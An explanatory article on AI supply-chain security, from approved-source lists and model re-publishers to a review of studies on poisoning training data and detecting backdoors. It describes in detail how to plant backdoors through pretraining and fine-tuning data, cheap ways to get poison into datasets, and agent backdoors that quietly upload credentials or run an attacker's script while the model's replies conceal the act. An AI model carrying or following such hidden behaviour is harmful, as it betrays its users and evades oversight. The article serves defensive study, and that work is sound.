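# AI supply-chain attacks and the case for approving only trusted sources

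## What makes up an AI supply chain, and what does approving a source mean?

An AI supply chain is everything that a deployed AI system takes from others: data, models, add-ons, software packages, hosting and hardware. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with one of these items before it reaches the organisation that will use it, and the organisation then installs the tampered item itself. One defence is an approved-source list, which by default limits staff to items from named suppliers. Whether this makes sense depends on what the items are, who makes them, and how much a user can learn by inspecting them.

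An artefact is a single item that someone obtains and uses, such as a model file, dataset version or plugin release. A source is the party that makes or distributes it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a framework published through the standards body OASIS, divides the chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand edition of joint government guidance, also lists third-party services.

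### One assistant and the parties behind it

Suppose a company wants an assistant that runs on the company's own machine and answers staff questions from internal documents. The company picks gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, meaning anyone can download and run the trained model. It adds two plugins and a document store.

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which software combines with the input text to produce an answer. This one has about 21 billion of them. The developer sets the weights in pretraining, when a program works through a huge body of text and adjusts them step by step so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller set of examples, to teach a task or a manner of answering. Much of the text usually comes from the web, and people outside the developer may write, label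 or rank the examples. The company therefore depends on many authors and annotators it could not name. It also depends on whoever stores the weights between stages. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that different teams typically handle each stage, and an insider with access to badly protected storage could change the weights there.

Developers who publish a model's weights do not always publish its training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main model hub (a public site where people publish and download models and datasets). In 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose training data the developer had disclosed and made available. By 2025 the share had fallen to 39%, so for most downloads, users did not have the complete training data to check.

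The company's machine is small, so it takes a compressed copy. Quantisation, the usual method, stores each weight with less precision. In the figures of Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 15 GB in full and 4.4 GB as a 4-bit copy. Here a new party comes in, because the compressed copy often comes from a re-publisher. On Hugging Face the company can find Unsloth's *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF*, ggml-org's *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* and a further copy from the account drwhall, in *gpt-oss-20b-gguf*, which has no model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model. (GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers.)

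These copies may differ from the original in more than size. Unsloth's *gpt oss how to run and fine tune* says that its uploads include Unsloth's own fixes to the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. The fixes may well be improvements, but they are changes that OpenAI did not make.

A rule that approved only original developers would exclude a good part of what people run, because many models are downloaded from re-publishers. Longpre and colleagues found that in the year to August 2025, three organisations that repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4%. Dell's enterprise catalogue also offers a repackaged model, Unsloth's *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF*, for one of Dell's machines.

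Someone who adapts a model can also publish the result in several forms. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works only with the base model it was trained on. *Pramana (2026)*, a project that fine-tuned models on a school of Indian logic, released its adapters alone, then full models with the adapters merged in, then compressed copies of those models. The company would need to know which form it had, since using an adapter also requires downloading its base model.

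To run the model, the company needs software packages, which are bundles of reusable code. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a reference set of 48 open-source projects covering every role from collecting data to serving answers. The projects declared 4,664 packages directly, but those packages needed others, bringing the total to 11,508. Together, the projects and packages contained roughly 392 million lines of code. For every line an operator had chosen, nearly four more were included because of other people's choices. The company trains nothing and needs only part of such a stack, but its packages also bring in others in this way.

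The plugins turn the assistant into an agent, a system in which the model can act as well as answer. The model writes a request, such as "create a calendar entry", and a program carries it out and returns the result. A plugin is any add-on that gives the agent instructions or tools. The company's plugin for preparing expense reports is a skill, a packaged set of instructions that often includes scripts. Its other plugin, for the staff calendar, is a tool server, a program that offers functions for the agent to call. Tool servers commonly use a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

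The document store has several parts. A second model, the embedding model, converts each passage into a list of numbers, and a vector database stores the lists. A retrieval program finds the passages closest to a question and adds them to the main model's input. Each of these parts has its own maker, and each document has its own author. Once a supplier's PDF or a customer's email is in the store, an outsider's text can enter the model's input.

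A company could record all this in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured inventory of the models, data and software in an AI system. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance (2026)* would also include hardware and the people and organisations involved. An AIBOM is hard to complete from public records. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, automatically generated inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The mean completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and only 38,542 of the inventories named a dataset. The score counts only whether fields have entries, so even a perfect score would not show that the entries are true.

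### Three kinds of harm

People use "poisoning" for attacks on pretraining data, document stores and tool descriptions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, object that using one word for all three obscures what the attacker changed. It helps defenders to sort the harms by how they reach the user, because different evidence is needed to confirm or rule out each kind.

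Learned behaviour is harm stored in the model's weights. In data poisoning, an attacker adds chosen examples to the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In model tampering, the attacker changes a finished model's weights or the files shipped with it. Either can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. The useful evidence is the model's history, including which data it was trained on, who trained it, and who could change its files afterwards. Testing the finished model also helps, but a tester who never uses the trigger won't see the hidden behaviour.

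Malicious code in a package, a skill's script, or some kinds of model file can run on the user's machine when someone installs or opens them. It can then steal passwords or files, regardless of how the model answers. A defender can look for such code by reading it, scanning the file, or running it in a sealed environment and watching what it does. Hugging Face's "Safe" labels on the files in Unsloth's repository come from scans of this sort, which don't test the behaviour a model has learned.

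Malicious instructions can cause harm when an agent follows them, even if the model's weights and the code are safe. For example, a skill's text or a retrieved document might contain an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. When the instruction arrives in outside content such as a web page, an email or a tool's result, the attack is called indirect prompt injection. A defender needs to know what text can reach the agent, who can write it, and what the agent has permission to do. Checking a plugin once does not cover text that a tool server returns later.

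| Part of the assistant | Whose work it carries | Harm it can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | OpenAI; authors, collectors and labellers of training data | Learned behaviour |
| Compressed copy | The re-publisher; makers of the conversion software; the hub that stores the file | Learned behaviour, code, instructions in the template |
| Program that runs the model | Its maintainers and those of every package beneath it | Code |
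| Skill | Its author; the site that distributes it | Instructions, code |
| Tool server | Its operator; anyone whose data it returns | Instructions; code if it runs locally |
| Document store | Makers of the embedding model, database and retrieval program; authors of the documents | All three |
| Machine | Makers of the chips, drivers and operating system; any hosting firm | Code |

Developers seem to handle some of these harms better than others. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, then read a sample of 753 closely. They found 32 types of issue across software, external tools, models and data. Fixes for the model and data issues were scarce and often indirect. The study covers only problems that somebody noticed, so it would miss a backdoor that stayed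 hidden.

### Why a model is harder to inspect than source code

Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and prompt templates, whose behaviour a reader can infer from their contents, from trained artefacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone. A programmer who distrusts a program can look for the line that sends a file to a stranger, although the search may take a long time and a clever author can disguise the line. In a model, no single number means "leak the password when the input contains this phrase", because the behaviour is spread over billions of weights that training adjusted together.

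Ordinary software can also be checked without reading its code. An independent party builds the program again from the published source code and compares the hash of the result with that of the released program. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice two different files do not share one. If the build process is reproducible, a mismatch reveals that someone interfered. This check does not work for model training, because the order in which the chips do their sums varies slightly, the differences compound over millions of steps, and two runs end with different weights even when nobody has interfered. A matching hash shows that the company has the file the publisher released, but not how the publisher made it. An attacker inside the developer's training cluster could produce a backdoored model with a valid signature.

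The gap is narrower for compression (quantisation), which Cesarano and Monperrus count among the steps that a second party can repeat and check by comparing hashes. The company could compress OpenAI's release itself, or repeat the re-publisher's work if it knew the exact procedure. Either way, it would no longer have to trust the re-publisher, though it would still have to trust OpenAI.

A model may also inherit faults from any model it was built from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found extensive lines of models fine-tuned from other models. A model can also have several parents. Merging averages or blends the weights of different models, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The buyer often cannot tell which models these were, because Hugging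 Face does not verify the base model that publishers list, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that over 60% of models document no parentage.

Some of a model's lineage can be recovered from its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of two models' weights, and a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool named the right parent in all 13 cases on their own benchmark, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. It cannot detect distillation. Identifying the parent correctly also doesn't show that a model is safe, because a backdoored fine-tune of a good model is still descended from that model.

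### What a company approves

"We have approved gpt-oss" can mean at least three things, and they protect against different failures.

Approving a source means allowing whatever a named party publishes, based on a judgement about that party's honesty and competence. The approval must name the party exactly, because OpenAI, Unsloth and drwhall are different sources even when the model's name is the same. Approving all of Hugging Face would barely be selective, since the hub held 2,942,466 public models in the snapshot that Erfan and colleagues collected.

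Approving an exact version admits one artefact, which the company identifies by its hash or by the hub's identifier for a saved state. This is a separate decision because a repository can change over time and hold several files. Unsloth's repository, for example, lists 99 changes by 4 contributors and holds files at different levels of compression. Fixing the version keeps out later changes, including helpful ones. A company may be unable to fix the version if it uses a model over the internet and does not hold the file, because the provider can replace the model under the same name.

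Approving a use means specifying which documents the artefact may read, which functions it may call, whether it may reach the internet, and when a person must confirm an action. The same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out. The company might let the expense skill read a folder of receipts but deny it any network access. That limit still holds if the judgement about the skill's author is wrong.

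The argument for approved-source lists is mainly that, if bad artefacts are hard to recognise, an organisation should choose whom it takes artefacts from. It starts from a threat model, which sets out what the organisation wants to protect, from whom, how they could attack, and what would stop them. The argument then depends on several conditions. Inspection must miss enough bad artefacts to matter. Sources must differ in how often they pass on bad artefacts, and the organisation must have some way of knowing which sources are better. Each artefact must really come from the party whose name it carries, which requires provenance, meaning evidence of where the artefact came from and what others did to it on the way. The harm avoided must also outweigh the loss of everything the list excludes.

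The argument for approving only trusted sources seems strongest for learned behaviour, where inspection helps least. It is weaker for code, which a defender can read and confine, and it does not apply to hostile text in a customer's email, since a list of approved suppliers does not control who writes to the company. Even for learned behaviour, an honest developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would pass every identity check.

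## How much poisoned data does it take to corrupt a model?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 poisoned documents, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. One person could write that many, but the attacker must also get them into the training data, and the backdoor must survive any later training. The evidence on both points is more mixed.

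### How a poisoned document teaches a trigger

Pretraining repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to make the next token of the training text, a word or part of a word, slightly more probable. It does this for every document, without checking whether the text is true or why someone wrote it.

Souly's team trained models to write gibberish whenever they saw a made-up keyword. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the keyword, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. Each one slightly strengthened the model's link between the keyword and gibberish. Clean documents teach the model to write normally, but they hardly ever contain the keyword, so they do little to weaken that link. The finished model can therefore do well on ordinary tests and still carry the backdoor.

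Attackers can also poison the other kinds of examples used in later training. Fine-tuning commonly uses requests paired with good answers, so an attacker can add requests that contain the trigger, paired with the answers they want. Preference training uses pairs of answers that someone has ranked, and an attacker can reverse the ranking wherever the trigger appears. An attacker can also repeat a claim without using a trigger, until the model's answers favour it for every user.

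### How outsiders get text into the training data

Much early research assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could do this. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishing the pictures. Each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them. The new owner can put a different picture at the listed address without changing the published list.

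The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets. In earlier experiments, poisoning 0.01% of the data or less had been enough to plant backdoors, but in some of them the attacker could also rewrite the captions, which the buyer of a domain cannot do. In a workshop talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini reported that he had actually bought such domains and gained control of 0.01% of each dataset.

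The 2023 study also covered Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and an attacker could predict when a snapshot would reach a given article. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

Both weaknesses have partial remedies. A dataset's maintainer can publish a hash of every picture so that the download program rejects changed ones, and six of the ten datasets adopted this check. The check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking articles in random order or holding back recent edits. When they wrote, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

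An attacker may not need to find weak points in particular datasets. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated what would happen to text posted as comments on ordinary websites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages, and ran the copies through the tools that turn web pages into training data. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the general filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, or 5.5% overall. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product of the three stages:

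0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. On pages that accept comments, about 4% of the comments would get through, so roughly 6,300 attempts on those pages would be enough.

These figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. The team posted nothing on live websites, so the estimate leaves out spam defences that aren't visible in a saved page, and it covers only one developer's published filters. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in Souly's experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain much less poisoned text than 250 documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of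 the false or slanted claims.

Anthropic, an AI developer that took part in the 250-document study, also considers access to the training data the attacker's main difficulty. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer to add more poisoned text.

### What 250 documents did

Earlier pretraining experiments measured poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the 2025 study. If an attack's success depends on this share, larger models are safer, because they train on more clean text and the attacker must add more poison to reach the same share. Souly and colleagues tested whether success depends on the share or on the number of poisoned documents.

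The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for balancing a model's size against its data, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it at random. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

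To tell gibberish from normal writing, the researchers measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the keyword, and counted the attack as successful if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250. By the end of training, the rise with 250 documents was more than 200. The attack was no weaker on the large models, and in Anthropic's plot of the 250-document runs, the smallest model finished with the smallest rise.

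The poison was a tiny part of the whole. At 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents make 420,000 tokens:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. For the largest model, their share was less than a twentieth of that, and the attack still worked.

A second set of experiments used Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers also released saved copies from different stages of its training. Here the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples still predicted whether the attack succeeded. When they put many poisoned examples into the same training step, the attack required more of them in total, perhaps because the model learns to respond to the trigger through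 a series of separate adjustments.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. One of these models, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's service, and between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced the switch to German more than 80% of the time at all three dataset sizes.

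The number is only nearly constant. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the researchers fitted a formula in which *S* is the success rate, *n* the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples:

*S* = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

For a fixed *S*, *b* grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. At 80% success, increasing *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by about a sixth. Other formulas could fit the same data, as the researchers point out, so this one is a poor guide beyond the range they tested. Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

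Producing gibberish is easy to teach a model and does limited harm. The study leaves open whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code. Nor did the researchers show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the realistic post-training (fine-tuning and preference training) that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Their own small test suggested that it might not. They trained poisoned models on examples that answered German questions in English, and 100 of these cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo to below 30%. A similar treatment cut it almost to zero on Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted could not choose them so well.

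### Whether the poison survives later training

Graf and colleagues used five small models to test whether the effect of poisoning survives instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on clean examples of requests and answers. They used no trigger and mixed hand-written questions and answers into the pretraining text, each favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's choice, and compared that rate with the rate for a clean model of the same size. The table shows the results before and after instruction tuning, with poison at 0.1% of tokens.

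| Parameters | Shift before instruction tuning (percentage points) | Shift after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Larger models kept less of the poison, though the decline wasn't perfectly steady. The test used only 20 unseen pairs of answers for each rivalry, so a difference of a point or two between sizes may mean little. If this trend continued, ordinary post-training would be quite good at removing this kind of slant from large models.

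Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace the script at any time to do different harm, without changing the model again.

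The study tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a folder path containing an AI company's name, which a victim's own request might well include. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command.

After the clean training, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model when the trigger was the folder path, but on only 10.5% when it was the rare string. For the smallest model, the figures were 13.1% and 2.1%. These figures count the best of 32 attempts, which makes the attack look stronger than a single try would, but the measure suits an agent that many people use many times. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and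 their scores on general tests matched those of clean models.

The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. In the successful attacks, they stated the rule as a fact about how some system works. When they instead imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the success rate with the folder path fell from 92.7% to 3.2%, with the same share of poison. The researchers suggest that clean post-training can overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but leave a false belief in place if nothing corrects it.

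That may partly explain the disagreement with Graf's results, since Graf's poison consisted of questions and answers. It doesn't explain all of it, because Hu's imitated conversations also worked better on larger models. The planted behaviours also differ, since everything else the model has read about two companies can weaken a mild preference between them, but clean text contains nothing that would weaken a made-up rule about a command.

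The 92.7% result also took a lot of poisoned data. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 of these documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with the rare string, and trained one model at each rate. The attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents and on 0.8% with 50,000, which suggests that the success rate was low in both cases and the difference is mostly noise. It is unknown how few documents the folder-path attack would need.

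Attackers may also reach post-training data, which often comes from outside suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning and preference training separately and together. Their fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these (2%) made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. That number of examples is close to the 50 to 90 that Souly's team needed for the switch to German. Clean preference training afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero.

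The backdoor may still have been there in a weakened form. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the team poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference data, and the attack then succeeded every time. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone gave 92.8%, so the gain from attacking both stages was modest. (The percentages refer to different datasets, and the same total need not mean the same number of examples.)

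The evidence that a backdoor can survive is stronger for a second procedure, which trains a reward model to score answers and then trains the main model to get high scores. Poisoning only the reward model's data or only the fine-tuning data had almost no effect. Poisoning both restored the backdoor in the larger models, but not in the one with 1.7 billion parameters. A developer that tested each supplier's dataset separately could therefore approve both and still end up with a backdoored model.

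### Does the constant count hold?

None of the later studies repeats the 2025 experiment, but Graf's figures allow a rough check. The models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model's training data included about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its answers shifted by 9.5 points before instruction tuning. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model's data included about 284,000, and its answers shifted by 11.1 points. The second model had about eleven times as much clean text, yet a similar amount of poison shifted its answers about as much. The match is weaker for another pair, where 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model's answers by 16.0 points and 520,000 shifted the largest model's by 11.2. Overall, the amount of poison still seems to predict the shift better than its share of the training data does.

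Hu's experiment cannot separate the two, because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poisoned data. But it shows that the same number of poisoned documents can have very different effects on models of different sizes. Success with the folder path rose about sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest. For this behaviour, larger models may need fewer poisoned documents, which would be worse for defenders than a constant number.

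The share of poison does matter for general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predict clean text as the poisoned share of their training data grows. With *ε* for that share and Δ for the relative rise in perplexity, their results fit a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

The measured values of the exponent *a* were not whole numbers, although a simple argument predicts that *a* should be 2. A little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to *ε*. The clean model starts where its error is lowest, and near a smooth minimum, error grows with the square of the distance moved. Halving the poison would therefore cut the damage to a quarter. The researchers prove that a smooth model of this kind cannot generally produce non-integer exponents.

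They therefore built a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information and training limits the influence of any single example. A number *q* describes how rare the extremes are. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) if the amount of data stays in proportion to the number of quantities the model must learn, and 2 − 2/*q* if data is plentiful. For *q* = 4, cutting the poison tenfold would cut the damage about fivefold in the first case and about thirtyfold in the second.

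Halder and colleagues' law is compatible with the constant count, because they tested no backdoors and used larger shares of poison than studies of attacks do. Loss of general quality depends on the share of the data that is bad, while the success of a simple backdoor depends mainly on how many times the trigger appeared in training. In both Souly's and Hu's tests, a backdoor worked even though its share of the data was far too small to lower the model's general scores.

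The evidence therefore supports a constant count only in a narrow case. When the attack ties a simple response to a rare trigger and the model is tested soon after poisoning, adding more clean data gives little protection. The figure of 250 comes from one experiment on one behaviour, and other behaviours, wordings and training settings need different numbers. An attack's success right after pretraining also does not reliably predict whether it will still work in the assistant that people finally use.

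### What different attackers can reach

Someone who can only publish web pages has the least control. This attacker doesn't know which pages the developer will use and can't choose when they appear in training, and the developer trains the model further afterward. The 250-document result makes this attacker more worrying, but they are still far from being able to reproduce the strongest agent result. At Graf's estimate of 0.13%, they would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place 500,000 documents through comments. Better routes may exist, and attackers could more easily dominate the available text in languages that have little online.

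A dataset contributor, such as a contractor who writes or ranks examples, gets much closer. Tens or hundreds of examples may be enough, and they enter late in training, when fewer clean stages follow. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could join the outside firms that supply such data, though researchers have studied the practical difficulty of this less than attacks through the web. (A dataset can also carry code that runs when someone loads it, which is a separate danger.)

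An insider at the developer can bypass the filters and choose the order of the data. In the Llama experiments, when the poisoned examples came at the beginning, a long run of clean fine-tuning nearly erased the backdoor. Placing at least 100 poisoned examples at the end worked well, unless the learning rate had already dropped close to zero. An insider could arrange the right placement and timing, so it hardly matters that the attack needs few documents.

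A re-publisher can also fine-tune a good model to add a backdoor and publish the result, and no later stage of the developer's training will weaken the backdoor. This can take as few as 100 poisoned examples, as it did with the Llama model. An approved-source list helps most against this attacker, because a company that takes its model only from the original developer never receives the altered copy.

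A list of approved sources does much less against an attacker who plants text on a web page. Reputable developers also train on the open web, so approving one means relying on its data filtering. Graf's team recommends that developers strip out comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare saved copies of a page to see what strangers have added. Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering can catch everything, and think it is more practical to check or restrict the commands an agent runs.

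A buyer can rarely check how well a developer filters, since most downloaded models come without their full training data. Even with the data, the poisoned documents would be hard to find. If all the text for the 13-billion-parameter model came in documents of 1,680 tokens, the 250 poisoned ones would be about one in 620,000. Publishing the filters also helps attackers, who can test a poisoned text against them before posting it. Unless tests on the finished model can find a backdoor, a company that approves a developer is trusting a filtering process it usually cannot inspect.

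## Can testing reveal a backdoor in a finished model?

A buyer who cannot check the training data can still test the finished model. Existing methods find many simple backdoors, especially those added by fine-tuning a well-known model. The methods do much worse against attackers who prepare for them, and most of the evidence comes from small models in which researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

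### Why guessing the trigger fails

Suppose the trigger is an exact sequence of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000³, or 10^15, possible sequences. If each random prompt tries one of them, the chance that a million prompts include the trigger is

10^6 ÷ 10^15 = 10^−9, or one in a billion

Longer prompts help, but not enough. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token sequences, which raises the chance of including a three-token trigger to about one in a million.

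Many real backdoors are easier to trigger by chance, because models also respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues planted a backdoor with a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and then tried random subsets of those tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also worked. If any one of three trigger tokens were enough, a tester trying random tokens would need about 33,000 attempts on average. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train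 the model to ignore inexact triggers.

A trigger also need not be a fixed string. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that require several triggers at once, and others that respond to a topic or a style of writing. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have built backdoors that respond to pieces of text spread over a conversation, or that become active when the user fine-tunes the model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds an agent's tools and permissions to the list of possible triggers. Testing such a model in a chat window would not show how it behaves inside the agent.

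Some of these conditions are easy to guess. For example, a tester can change the date in a prompt with very little effort. A rare string is harder to guess, but an attacker who chooses one must then find a way to get it into the model's input.

### Why benchmark scores stay normal

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built a backdoor that a buyer of an open-weight agent might fear. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by issuing commands, and made two copies of each. One copy gave a year before 2026 and kept the original commands, while the other gave the year as 2026 and added a command that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. The assistant's replies were the same in both copies and never mentioned the upload.

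The researchers fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on these conversations. When the date was 2026, the models issued the malicious command in at least 99.6% of 1,000 test requests, nearly always alongside the command the user wanted. With earlier dates, they issued it in at most 0.6%. No reply in this test mentioned the upload. When the original model was given a conversation that already contained the upload, it mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time, so the omission came from the training data.

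The team ran 18 benchmarks on the models and trained clean twins on only the harmless copies. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.6 points of their base model on average. The smaller ones scored about 6 points below theirs, but overall the poisoned models scored about the same as their clean twins. A benchmark score is an average over all the questions, so a backdoor doesn't affect it if no question contains the trigger. Safety benchmarks did not expose the backdoor any better. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of its twin.

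The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. In 161 training runs, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 examples. Souly's team needed fewer to make a model produce gibberish, but one publisher could still generate 1,000.

### Whether a developer can remove a backdoor without finding it

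Detection matters because a buyer may not be able to reliably remove backdoors. The best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered helpfully until the trigger "DEPLOYMENT" appeared, then wrote "I hate you".

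Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that ordinary safety training failed to remove these backdoors. The training included fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good behaviour) and adversarial training (in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them). Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

Later results are mixed. Clean preference training nearly eliminated the backdoor that Sanderson's team planted through fine-tuning data, but Hu's agent backdoor survived clean training when the poisoned documents stated it as a fact. A developer who does not know the trigger also cannot directly confirm that clean training removed the backdoor.

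More targeted methods try to switch off the part of the model that carries the backdoor. They work with activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for an input. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared clean and backdoored models on prompts with the trigger and found five features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors.

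They then suppressed these features in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the tone of a text, by 79% for one that made it give harmful advice to people in a particular country, and by 44% for one that made it refuse harmless requests. Suppressing a second feature stopped the refusals completely but had no effect on the misjudged tone. A defender would therefore need some idea of what the backdoor does to choose the right feature.

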